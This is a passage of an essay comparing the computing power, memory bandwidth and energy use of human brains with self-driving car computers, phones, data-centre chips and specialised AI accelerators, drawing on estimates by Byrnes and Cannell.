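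Tesla then released v14.1 Lite, partly to deal with the heat. Dashcam footage that an owner posted on 21 August shows a car running this version drive over a log at 32 mph without braking, on a wet and foggy road. Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* quotes the owner, who accepted that he should have been watching but thought the car should have stopped anyway. The incident is weak evidence about the chip, since AI4 might have missed the log too, but it shows how much a supervised system can still depend on the driver.

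The explanation changed again on 3 December 2026, at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting. Musk said HW3's effective bandwidth should have been a third of AI4's but was an eighth because of a fault in a controller. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, concludes that the retrofit announced in April is now practically ruled out, with owners getting a discount or a transfer of their software package instead. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), adds that Musk blamed the design of the chip's internal network, which Tesla bought from another company. He didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla found the fault.

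The same report calculates that if AI4 has a bandwidth of 224 GB/s, an eighth of that is 28 GB/s, or about 40% of the 68 GB/s that Tesla advertised. The intended ratio supports the 224 GB/s figure for AI4, since 68 is close to a third of 224 but far from a third of 384. At 36 cycles a second, 28 GB/s lets the chip fetch about 0.8 GB per cycle, instead of the 1.9 GB that the advertised bandwidth would have allowed.

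### Is HW3 below the minimum?

Tesla had strong reasons to make HW3 work. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) calculated that upgrading even a million cars, at $3,000 to $5,000 each, would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Owners were also suing. Tesla probably looked hard for a workaround before giving up, so its decision is good evidence that HW3 can't run the kind of driverless software Tesla knows how to write.

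It is much weaker evidence about arithmetic. Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras* interprets Musk's April statement as describing a limit on memory bandwidth, not processing power, and the December statement supports that reading. Nobody has tested a chip with HW3's 74 TOPS but without its memory fault. Musk's account of the fault is convenient for Tesla because it shifts some of the blame to a supplier. But it is consistent with the designers' 2019 slides, which list the memory controller and on-chip interconnect among the parts Tesla took from existing industry designs.

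The cameras complicate the comparison further. AI4 cars have cameras of about 5 megapixels, four times as many pixels as HW3's, and Musk said an upgrade to HW3 cars would have to include them. The new cameras may be needed only because the new computer is built for them. Or the old cameras' images may not be good enough for driving unsupervised, in which case HW3 cars would have needed more than a faster chip.

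Tesla's software also changed while the chip stayed the same. The example in the 2019 slides is a convolutional network, a type that moves small filters across an image and reuses the same parameters at every position. HW3 suited such networks well. Its main memory was cheap and slow, but each of its neural network units had 32 MB of fast memory on the chip, so it could avoid most use of the main memory. The large networks that Tesla adopted later don't fit in the fast memory. Different research might have found driverless software that did.

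So 74 TOPS is not a lower bound on what driving takes. More generally, even HW3's designers couldn't tell how much computing driving needed before they had software that could do it. In 2019 Nvidia, a competitor, pointed out that Tesla was already working on a successor, which suggested that 144 TOPS wasn't enough. Musk now says that AI4 is enough, while Tesla plans a version called AI4 Plus with twice the memory and about 10% more computing. The upgrade doesn't prove him wrong, since memory makers retire old parts and carmakers like some spare capacity, but his earlier assurance about HW3 is a reason to wait for results.

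### Cars with nobody watching

Waymo has the best results so far. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found its cars involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own and covers only the places where it has chosen to operate, but a record that long is unlikely to be due to luck.

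The cars also make mistakes that few people would. On 11 November California barred them from freeways, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

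None of this shows how much computing power Waymo's cars use. The newest ones carry 13 cameras, 4 laser scanners and 6 radars, so the computer has a lot of data to process, although the lasers directly measure distances that a Tesla has to infer from images. The electrical power available in a car sets a loose upper limit on its computing. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on 700 watts. At that efficiency, a car that could spare two kilowatts for its computer could do nearly 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, well above the higher reference value for the brain, though Waymo's cars may use much less.

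The Chinese company Pony.ai is a better-documented case. Its latest driverless taxis use four Nvidia Orin chips with a combined rating of just over 1,000 TOPS, though some of that capacity is backup.

Tesla's driverless service runs on AI4, the smallest computer with a public rating to have reached this standard. The service began in Austin and had expanded to Dallas and Houston by April 2026. Musk said at the time that the expansion had caused no accidents or injuries. But when an analyst asked for miles per intervention, per accident and per fatality, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said the company tracks all three but gave no figures. The service was also far smaller than Waymo's. It shows that AI4 can drive some streets with nobody watching, but not yet that it can do so as safely as Waymo or a careful person.

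Musk says the main thing holding back the service is that the cars are too cautious and get stuck. Some get stuck at railway crossings, or wait at a red light that never changes. Several once queued in a left-turn lane in Austin because a Waymo had hit a bus ahead. A faster chip might not help much, because a stationary car has plenty of time to compute and may simply not have learned what to do.

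### Help from outside the car

When a Waymo can't interpret a situation, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The person doesn't steer, and the car can reject the suggestion. This normally works without the public noticing, but in December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sent so many confirmation requests that the replies were delayed, and some cars blocked the road while they waited.

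Such help adds little computation on average. If one person looks after forty cars, and a brain runs at the lower reference value of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, each car gets an average of 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s of human thought, about 1% of AI4's rating. This average understates the help's importance, because the help comes when the car's computer has failed. A human driver handles those moments alone, so a fair comparison has to treat the computer as doing slightly less than the whole job of driving.

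Driving safely, unlike getting unstuck, can hardly depend on remote help, because a person in an office can't react in time to a child running into the road. Musk says a Tesla needs no mobile or Wi-Fi connection to drive safely.

Maps also allow some of the computing to be done outside the car. Before Waymo opens in a city, it builds a detailed three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, with much of the heavy processing done in data centres. The car can then compare what its sensors detect with the map, which is easier than working out an unfamiliar junction without one. Tesla relies less on detailed maps, but it too releases its driverless software area by area, after checking for awkward junctions and bad road markings.

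Human drivers also rely on something like a stored map. A commuter knows which lane to be in before the sign appears, using knowledge that took years to collect but takes almost no effort to use. It would be unfair to count the car's map against it while ignoring the commuter's memory. But a competent driver can also cope in a town they have never seen, which no driverless service can yet do.

### A much thinner margin than for talking

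Low-precision operations aren't quite FLOPs, but the signals at a synapse aren't very precise either, and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. If we count these operations as FLOPs, the driving computers compare with the two reference values as follows.

| Computer | Operations per second, rated | Compared with 10¹⁴ | Compared with 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot's phone chip | 3 × 10¹² | 30 times less | 300 times less |
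| Tesla HW3, one chip | 7 × 10¹³ | slightly less | 14 times less |
| Tesla AI4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | nearly 3 times more | 4 times less |
| Four Nvidia Orins | 10¹⁵ | 10 times more | about the same |
| Tesla AI5 | 2 × 10¹⁵ or more | at least 20 times more | at least twice as much |

To hold a conversation, an 8-billion-parameter language model needs about 1/600 of the lower value for the brain, but every computer in the table that has driven without supervision is rated above that value. At the lower value, the driving share of the brain is 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a single HW3 chip exceeds that. AI4 is rated below the whole brain only if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or more. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the driving share is 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and AI4 falls within that range.

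Much of the difference between talking and driving comes from the input. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and a language model receives it as text, after a person has already described the world in words. HW3's cameras deliver 354 million pixels per second at 12 bits each, or over 4 billion bits per second, about a hundred million times as much. Nearly all of this data shows tarmac, sky and parked cars, but the computer has to process it to identify them.

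The ratings overstate how much computation driving needs, by an amount that nobody outside the companies knows. Carmakers buy spare capacity for future software, count backup chips in the ratings, and never reach the peak. If a third of AI4's rated capacity does useful work, its software uses about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second. That is roughly equal to the lower brain estimate, whereas the full rating is nearly three times that estimate. Better software could reduce the requirement further, as v14 Lite suggests, since it brought much of AI4's behaviour to a chip with a fraction of the bandwidth, though only for supervised driving. Openpilot's phone chip, the only computer here that is clearly less powerful than a brain on either estimate, is also limited to supervised driving.

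## When does memory, not arithmetic, set the limit?

The comparisons so far mostly count operations, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. When a language model writes for one person, fetching usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. The fast storage beside a chip's arithmetic units typically holds only megabytes, while a model's parameters take up gigabytes of main memory. So for each token, the chip fetches nearly every parameter, does one multiplication and one addition with it, and overwrites it with another. It then has to fetch them again for the next token.

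This puts a limit on how fast a model can write:

- tokens per second: at most the memory bandwidth ÷ the bytes of parameters read for each token

For a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each:

- bytes read per token: 8 × 10⁹ × 0.5 = 4 GB
- bandwidth for 10 tokens a second: 4 GB × 10 = 40 GB/s

At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the same model needs 160 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Storing the parameters with fewer bits, called quantisation, therefore makes a model generate text faster and take up less space.

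*RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the time a chip spends fetching data from memory with the time it spends on arithmetic. On a phone that can do 10¹³ operations per second and fetch 77 GB/s, each token of the 4-bit model takes 1.6 milliseconds of arithmetic and 52 of fetching, so the arithmetic units are busy about 3% of the time. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models a range of data-centre chip designs, puts the figure at 1% or less when the chips serve few users.

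When a model reads a prompt, however, the chip can process many tokens together and fetch each parameter once for all of them. A phone's arithmetic rating therefore matters for reading a long pasted page, and its memory bandwidth for writing the reply.

Long conversations increase the amount of data to fetch, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them back each time it writes a new one. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, these results take up about 130 kilobytes per earlier token. They total 0.26 GB after 2,000 tokens, which hardly affects speed, but after about 30,000 tokens they reach 4 GB, as much as the 4-bit parameters, and the maximum speed is halved.

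### Phones, laptops and graphics cards

Apple doesn't advertise its phones' memory bandwidth in GB/s, but we can estimate it. iClarified's *A20 Pro Leak Points to 7-Core GPU and 96-Bit Memory Interface* (2026) reported from leaked diagrams that the iPhone 18 Pro's chip exchanges 96 bits at a time with its memory, up from 64 in the iPhone 17 Pro. If both phones' memory makes 9.6 billion transfers a second, as in Apple's M5 computers, the bandwidth would be 77 GB/s for the iPhone 17 Pro and 115 GB/s for the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple advertises 50% more bandwidth for the new phone, which is consistent with the increase from 64 to 96 bits.

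Apple is more open about its computers. It gives a memory bandwidth of 170 GB/s for the M6, a desktop chip, and says this is 10% more than the M5, which is also in its laptops (Apple, 2026). Two faster laptop chips are the M5 Pro, at 307 GB/s (Tom's Hardware, *Apple launches new MacBook Pros powered by M5 Pro, M5 Max*, 2026), and the M5 Max, at 614 GB/s (MacRumors, *Apple Debuts M5 Pro and M5 Max Chips*, 2026).

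| Hardware | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Most tokens per second, 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | The same at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro | about 77 | 19 | too big to fit |
| iPhone 18 Pro | about 115 | 29 | too big to fit |
| Laptop with M5 | about 155 | 39 | 10 |
| Laptop with M5 Pro | 307 | 77 | 19 |
| Laptop with M5 Max | 614 | 150 | 38 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 1,000 | 250 | 63 |
| H100 data-centre chip | 3,350 | 840 | 210 |

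At 4 bits, even the older phone has about twice the bandwidth needed for 10 tokens a second. Hidden reasoning is much harder to do quickly enough. At 19 tokens a second, writing 5,000 hidden tokens takes over four minutes, although the phone's arithmetic units could do the necessary operations in eight seconds.

Mixtures of experts reduce the fetching because the chip reads only the parameters it uses for each token. This helps explain why, in the phone benchmark described earlier, a mixture with 8 billion parameters, about a billion of them in use, finished sooner than an ordinary model with 2.6 billion. But the phone still has to store all 8 billion. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger mixture, at 4 bits per parameter means reading about 25 GB per token, so the M5 Ultra, a desktop chip with 1,200 GB/s, has enough bandwidth for nearly 50 tokens a second. But the model's 1.6 trillion parameters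 take up 800 GB, more than the 512 GB maximum memory of the M5 Ultra.

Real speeds fall below these limits, and the gap is larger on faster chips. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, each serving one user. With one of the models at 16 bits, the slowest chip, the L4, reached 81% of the limit set by its 300 GB/s memory bandwidth. The H100 reached only 27% of its limit, so it generated text only about four times as fast as the L4 despite having 11 times the bandwidth.

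Chen attributes the gap to the time the computer's main processor takes to start each of the many small steps in a calculation, which is the same however fast the memory is. Recording the whole sequence once and replaying it avoids most of this delay. Doing so made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast, which supports the explanation. But the H100 still reached only about a third of its limit, so something else must account for much of the gap.

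The software also determines how much a chip gains from quantisation. Going from 16 bits to 4 should make the L4 nearly four times as fast. In Chen's tests, one common program made it 5% faster and another made it 38% faster. A third, written for this kind of chip, made it 3.6 times as fast, generating 58 tokens a second.

Arithmetic speed has long improved faster than memory bandwidth. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Cannell's estimate that processors once did about one operation for each byte they could fetch, while graphics chips in 2022 could do up to a thousand at low precision. The newest iPhone continues the trend. Triggs (2026), in *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead*, reports that Apple doubled the number of compute units in the phone's neural accelerator, but warns that this doesn't necessarily double its performance. The phone's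 memory bandwidth rose by 50%, which is a better guide to how much faster it can write replies.

### Many users can share a fetch

A company that serves many people from one chip can avoid most of this waste. The chip fetches a parameter once and uses it for the next token of every user's reply before fetching another. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason data centres group requests into large batches.

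With 4-bit parameters, a single user's reply needs four operations per byte fetched. An RTX 4090 can do about 80, so it could serve about 20 users at once before arithmetic became the limit. Together they would get about 5,000 tokens a second, compared with at most 250 for one user alone. By the same calculation, an H100 with 8-bit parameters could serve about 300 users. In practice the number is lower, because each conversation has its own intermediate results, which the chip can't share between users.

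A phone serves only one user, so most of its rated speed goes unused while it generates text. A small model can partly remedy this by predicting the next few tokens for the main model to check in one pass. When the predictions are right, one fetch of the main model's weights from memory yields several tokens. Cars have the same problem as phones because a driving computer has to process its own camera images immediately and can't wait to combine them with another car's. One would therefore expect memory bandwidth to limit driving computers, and Musk said HW3 had too little of it for unsupervised driving.

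### Synapses store and compute

The brain stores and computes in the same place. The strength of a synapse is a stored number that also determines how much an arriving spike affects the next neuron, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory. All the synapses can work at once. Some chips copy this arrangement by putting memory beside the arithmetic circuits.

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain saves an enormous amount of energy by not moving its connection strengths over long distances. If a graphics chip held a network as big as the brain and read every connection strength from its memory 100 times a second, he estimates that moving the bits a few centimetres would take about 300 kilowatts. The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. It sends only spikes over long distances, and these come from its neurons, which are thousands of times fewer than its synapses.

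A computer that imitated the brain synapse by synapse would therefore need far more bandwidth than a chatbot does. A computer might match the brain's abilities with less, depending on how much of the information in the synapses is worth keeping. Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how much is.

### How much does a brain store?

Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 GB of learned information. He guessed that GPT-3's parameters would compress to 100 GB with little loss, and that they hold 100 times as much about subjects such as grammar, celebrities and insects as any person knows. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take up about 1 GB. He had already guessed that this sort of knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 GB. As a check, he noted that someone would accumulate 10 GB by permanently storing 100 bits every second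 for 25 years, a rate that seemed to him, if anything, too high.

10 GB spread over 10¹⁴ synapses is only 0.001 bits per synapse. Byrnes gives two explanations for why the brain would use so many synapses to store so little. First, the visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches that each handle one part of the view, and each patch probably has to learn for itself how to detect an edge. An artificial network can learn this once and reuse the same parameters everywhere. Second, synapses also do the computing, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

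In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. One was Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Those books would take up only about 3 GB as compressed text, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and he may have remembered what the pages looked like.

Neuroscientists' estimates of how much information a synapse could store are thousands of times higher than Byrnes's original figure. *Brain Efficiency* cites measurements from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that put the average precision of a synapse's strength at around 5 bits, enough to distinguish about 30 levels.

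| Estimate | Total | Bits per synapse | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB at most | 0.001 | Useful learned information |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 GB at most | 0.01 | Useful learned information |
| Precision of synapses | about 60 TB | 5 | Storage capacity |

These figures can all be right, because a system's capacity can far exceed what it has learned. Byrnes gives the example of a language model with 100 billion random parameters that has trained on a single token, and so has learned almost nothing despite its huge capacity. He thinks spare capacity is useful because a learner may need to keep track of a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, until the evidence favours a few. This would also explain why training a large model and then shrinking it tends to work better than training a small one from the start. Another person he consulted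 suggested that spare synapses help the brain to learn from fewer examples and to cope with neurons that misfire or die.

### Does compact storage cost more computation?

Cannell accepts that the brain's useful information may be far smaller than its capacity. But he objects that compact storage takes more computation to use, and this objection applies to any amount of information. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but a computer has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. An index of locations takes much more memory, but the computer can look up a point in a few steps. He thinks the brain uses this second kind of storage.

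He also thinks graphics cards are badly suited to a network like the brain's. He agrees with Byrnes that about 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses each second. But a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers, and a table of the brain's connections would be mostly empty:

- synapses: 10¹⁴
- table entries, if at most one in ten possible local connections exists: 10¹⁵
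- operations, if the card goes through the table 100 times a second: 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Nearly all of those operations would multiply by zero. A program could skip them by processing only the synapses that spikes reach, but it would have to fetch about a byte for each spike, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. Storing the synapses at 5 bits each would take about 2,600 cards with 24 GB each, or about 800 data-centre chips with 80 GB each. *Brain Efficiency* estimates roughly 1,000 chips, and adds that these could run about 1,000 copies of the brain at once, for the same reason that one chip can serve many chatbot users.

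All these figures are for running a copy of the brain's circuit, which Byrnes thinks is unnecessary. For instance, the cortex contains repeated groups of about 100 neurons, and he expects a programmer could write one function that does a group's job. He also challenges people who believe in a much larger memory to say what it contains. He believes programs that recognise speech, produce speech, label images or control robots each compress to less than 1 GB, so it is hard to see what would fill hundreds of gigabytes.

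One reader replied that Byrnes was "essentially assuming the conclusion", because his estimate assumes that a language model already stores everything human-level language requires. That criticism was fair in early 2023 but is weaker now, at least for conversation, because Gemma 4 E4B outperforms GPT-3 with far less computation per token and takes up only about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

That comparison doesn't rule out Cannell's trade-off. GPT-3 was probably far from the best use of its parameters, so the trade-off may still apply to the best possible programs. But it is less of a problem for a graphics card than he suggests. A card serving one user has more arithmetic capacity than it can use and too little memory bandwidth, so a program that stores less but needs several times as many operations could still run faster.

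Byrnes, however, underestimates the effect of his correction when he says that going from 10 GB to 100 GB hardly changes his conclusions. At 10 GB, an RTX 4090 could hold everything a person knows and read all of it 100 times a second. At 100 GB, it could hold only a quarter, and even with enough memory it could read everything only 10 times a second. His argument then depends on most knowledge being inactive at any moment, so that it can be kept in slower memory. That is plausible, since people often need reminding of things they know, but nobody has measured the active share. He also lists among his main doubts that his argument about memory may be "deeply confused" and that the true requirement may be 10 to 100 TB.

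Researchers could test the trade-off fairly by training models of different sizes with the same methods and data until they reach the same ability, then counting the operations each needs per answer. If the smaller models always needed many more operations, for example because they had to write longer hidden reasoning, Cannell would be right that compact storage requires more computation. The number of facts a parameter can hold also limits how small the store can be.

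Tests of human memory could check the 10 GB figure. Random digits can't be compressed, so counting how many someone remembers years later directly measures how many bits they have stored. The results so far support Byrnes. The champion who memorised a deck of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and anyone who memorised at that rate day and night for 25 years, forgetting nothing, would store less than 2 GB. But such tests miss what people know but can't report, such as how to balance or what makes a face familiar. Detailed maps of the cortex might help with this by showing how many synapses store the same information as others.

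## What do specialised chips change?

Running a language model takes the same number of operations on any chip. Specialised chips reduce the energy and time each operation takes, mostly by avoiding work other than the arithmetic itself.

### Where the energy goes

Engineers measure the energy of single operations in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second. In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that a general-purpose processor used about 70 pJ to carry out an instruction to add two 32-bit whole numbers. The addition itself took 0.1 pJ, and the processor used the rest to fetch and decode the instruction and move the numbers in and out of registers.

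Fetching numbers from main memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on them. Lee and Bruck (2026) compare the two in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, using figures from Horowitz and Google.

| Step | Energy (pJ) | Energy per byte (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point operation, older chip (45 nm) | up to 3.7 | |
| 32-bit floating-point operation, newer chip (7 nm) | 1.3 | |
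| Fetching 8 bytes from memory on the chip | 10 to 100 | 1 to 13 |
| Fetching 8 bytes from the stacked memory beside a data-centre chip | 250 to 450 | 31 to 56 |
| Fetching 8 bytes from graphics-card memory | 350 to 480 | 44 to 60 |
| Fetching 8 bytes from ordinary main memory | 1,300 | 160 |

Better manufacturing cut the energy of arithmetic to about a third, but fetching from ordinary memory takes as much as before.

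An accelerator avoids most of the instruction overhead by using a grid of units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Google's first accelerator had a grid of 256 by 256, so a single instruction could operate 65,536 units. The units pass numbers to their neighbours, so a whole row can use a number that was fetched from memory once. Low precision also saves energy. By Horowitz's figures, multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes about a fifteenth of the energy of multiplying two 32-bit ones, and there are fewer bits to fetch.

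These savings depend on keeping the grid busy. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives 0.1 to 5 pJ for the logic that performs one multiply-and-add, but 10 to 100 pJ per operation for complete graphics chips and similar accelerators. An H100 at its peak low-precision rating uses about 0.35 pJ per operation (700 watts divided by 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second). The higher figures therefore probably describe high-precision work or chips that are often idle until data arrives.

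When a chip generates text for one user, fetching parameters from memory takes most of the energy as well as most of the time. Fetching a 4-bit parameter takes about 80 pJ from ordinary memory, or about 20 pJ from stacked memory, while the two operations that follow can take less than 1 pJ, so better arithmetic circuits can save little energy. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a chip for controlling robots that uses 2 to 4 bits per parameter instead of 8, which cuts the energy of each run of the model by about two-thirds. Memory reads take half of the remaining energy. The accelerator itself would cover 4.6 mm² of silicon, and its connections to memory would cover 14.4 mm².

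### Keeping the model on the chip

The neural unit in a phone is a small accelerator that shares its memory with the main processor and the graphics unit. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Apple's has stayed at about 35 trillion operations a second since 2023, while the company has emphasised memory bandwidth. A phone has no fan and can supply only 1 to 10 watts. The smallest Gemma 4 model writes 52 tokens a second on a Samsung phone, so even at 10 watts it would use about 0.2 joules per token. Many phone programs use the graphics unit because it supports more kinds of operation than the neural unit.

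Some data-centre chips avoid main memory by holding all the parameters on the chip. Groq's chip can read its on-chip memory at about 80,000 GB/s, over 20 times the H100's memory bandwidth, but it holds only 230 MB. Running a Llama model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 576 chips in nine racks. Each user gets around 300 tokens a second, roughly ten times what an H100 delivers, at 1 to 3 joules per token. The chips can use this little energy per token only if many people share them. At 100 watts each, a low guess, 576 chips draw 58 kilowatts, or about 190 joules per token for a single user.

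Cerebras makes one chip out of an entire silicon wafer. The chip has nearly 60 times the area of an H100 and holds 44 GB of data, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives the Cerebras chip's speed with Llama 3.1 8B as about 2,000 tokens a second per user, compared with 600 for Groq.

IBM's NorthPole chip spreads its memory among its processing units and has been up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at image recognition. Each chip holds only a few hundred megabytes, so a large language model would have to run across many of them. On-chip memory takes much more silicon per bit than ordinary memory, so all these designs need either a small model or a lot of silicon.

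### One model per chip

The Canadian company Taalas builds the parameters of a single model permanently into the circuit. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. Ljubisa Bajic, who co-founded the company, reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* a speed of 17,000 tokens a second for one user, over eight times the Cerebras figure. He told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that one transistor can store a 4-bit parameter and multiply by it, but he wouldn't explain how.

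By his account, an HC1 card draws about 200 watts, or 0.012 joules per token. A server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts, or 0.015 joules per token if every card runs at full speed. Taalas itself measured the speed, and the 200 watts is a round number, but anyone can try the chip online.

The HC1 can never run a different model, although it has some ordinary memory for small adjustments to the one it has. Taalas can build a new model into the design by changing two layers of metal, and says it takes two months to get from a set of parameters to working cards, but owners of the old cards would have to replace them. The HC1 also needs 815 mm² of silicon, close to the largest chip that factories can print, for a model that fits in a phone's memory. Most of the model's parameters have only 3 or 6 bits, which Bajic acknowledges makes its answers somewhat worse.

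Two hundred watts is far too much for a phone, but the chip also runs much faster than a phone needs. If power fell in proportion to speed, 10 tokens a second would take about 0.12 watts. A real chip wouldn't get that low, because transistors leak current even when idle. Still, the design suggests that power may be less of an obstacle to a pocket device that can hold a conversation than silicon area and the need to replace the chip along with the model. In August 2026 AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, and it plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics chips.

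### Computing in memory and computing with spikes

Another way to shorten the distance data travels is to put arithmetic circuits inside the memory chips. Samsung has made memory that supplies data to its internal circuits four times as fast as to an outside processor. A prototype from the memory maker SK Hynix generated about 330 tokens a second for one user when running a 6.7-billion-parameter model. But the arithmetic circuits take up space that could have held data, and they are slower than those on an ordinary processor.

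The energy savings are less certain. Lee and Bruck quote the French company UPMEM, which says its memory chips cut the energy of an operation on a 64-bit number from 3,010 pJ to 170 pJ. (Lee works for SK Hynix, which has an interest in computing in memory.) But when researchers ran database programs on UPMEM hardware, some used 11% to 20% less energy and others 58% more. Computing in memory removes the long wires, but the chip still has to read the memory cells. In *Sangam* (2025), a design for language models, those reads and other data access take at least 80% of the energy.

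Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. They keep the strength of each artificial synapse beside the neuron that uses it, and they compute only when a spike arrives, so silent neurons use little energy. Intel's Loihi 2 has up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses. In 2025 researchers adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to it. In preliminary results, the adapted model ran up to three times as fast as a conventional language model on a small graphics chip and used half the energy. SpiNNaker 2, from Dresden and Manchester, simulates neurons on 152 small general-purpose processors per chip, which makes it easier to reprogram. It has run a small language model about as well as an LSTM, a type of network that was standard before today's chatbots.

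The largest spiking language models, the kind that neuromorphic chips run, are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models companies now offer. Ordinary models must be converted or retrained before they can run using spikes. Imitating spikes does not by itself make a chip as efficient as the brain. The Chinese machine Darwin Monkey has about 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and draws 2,000 watts, roughly 4,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain and 100,000 times as much per synapse.

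### Joules per word

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so someone speaking 2.5 words a second uses about 8 joules of brain energy per word. If talking uses 3% to 30% of the brain, and energy use is proportional to the amount of tissue, talking takes 0.24 to 2.4 joules per word.

For phones, we have to estimate. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) assumes that phone memory takes 20 pJ to deliver one bit. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits:

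- bits fetched per token: 8 × 10⁹ × 4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁰
- energy per token: 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 20 pJ = 0.64 joules

The 20 pJ is probably too high for a recent phone. At 19 tokens a second, the most an iPhone 17 Pro's bandwidth allows, the memory alone would draw 12 watts, more than the whole phone can supply. But the estimate leaves out the processor's energy use, which would raise it. A phone that drew 10 watts and wrote 10 tokens a second would use 1 joule per token, so the estimate of 0.64 joules is unlikely to be far off.

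Data centres use much less energy per token by serving many users at once. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the company's new chip, Jalapeño, with Nvidia's GB200 on GPT-OSS-120B, a model that uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. At their most efficient, Jalapeño processed 85,448 tokens a second per kilowatt and the GB200 processed 44,960, which is equivalent to 0.012 and 0.022 joules per token respectively.

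Those totals count about eight tokens read for every one written, and reading is cheaper. Charging all the energy to the written tokens would make the figures nine times higher. They also cover only the chips' rated power, and cooling and power delivery add perhaps 10% to 50%. With about 1.3 tokens to a word, the comparison looks like this:

| Speaker | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
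| Person, whole brain | | 8 |
| Person, talking's share of the brain | | 0.24 to 2.4 |
| Phone, 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Nvidia GB200, GPT-OSS-120B, many users | 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño, GPT-OSS-120B, many users | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.015 to 0.14 |
| Taalas HC1, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.015 to 0.02 |

The phone uses about a tenth of the whole brain's energy per word, which is within the range for talking's share of that energy, and the HC1 uses less than the bottom of that range. Cannell wrote in his exchange with Byrnes that the brain's language areas use many orders of magnitude less energy than a language model for the same task, but that isn't true of these models. The models don't match everything a speaker does, though, and long hidden reasoning reverses the result. If the phone wrote 1,000 hidden tokens before a 20-word reply,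 it would use about 660 joules, while the speaker's brain would use 160 joules saying the words.

The server figures also depend heavily on how many users share the chips. When Nvidia's chips ran fast enough to give each user 535 tokens a second, their energy use per token rose about a hundredfold, to 2.3 joules. OpenAI reports 0.04 joules per token for Jalapeño at the same speed.

A system that needs fewer operations than the brain doesn't necessarily use less energy. If the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 20 watts, each operation takes 0.2 pJ, while the phone uses about 40 pJ, or 200 times as much. The phone uses less energy per word only because it does about 1,900 times fewer operations. Tesla's HW3 computer draws 72 watts, compared with the brain's 20, even though one of its chips is rated slightly below the lower reference value for the brain.

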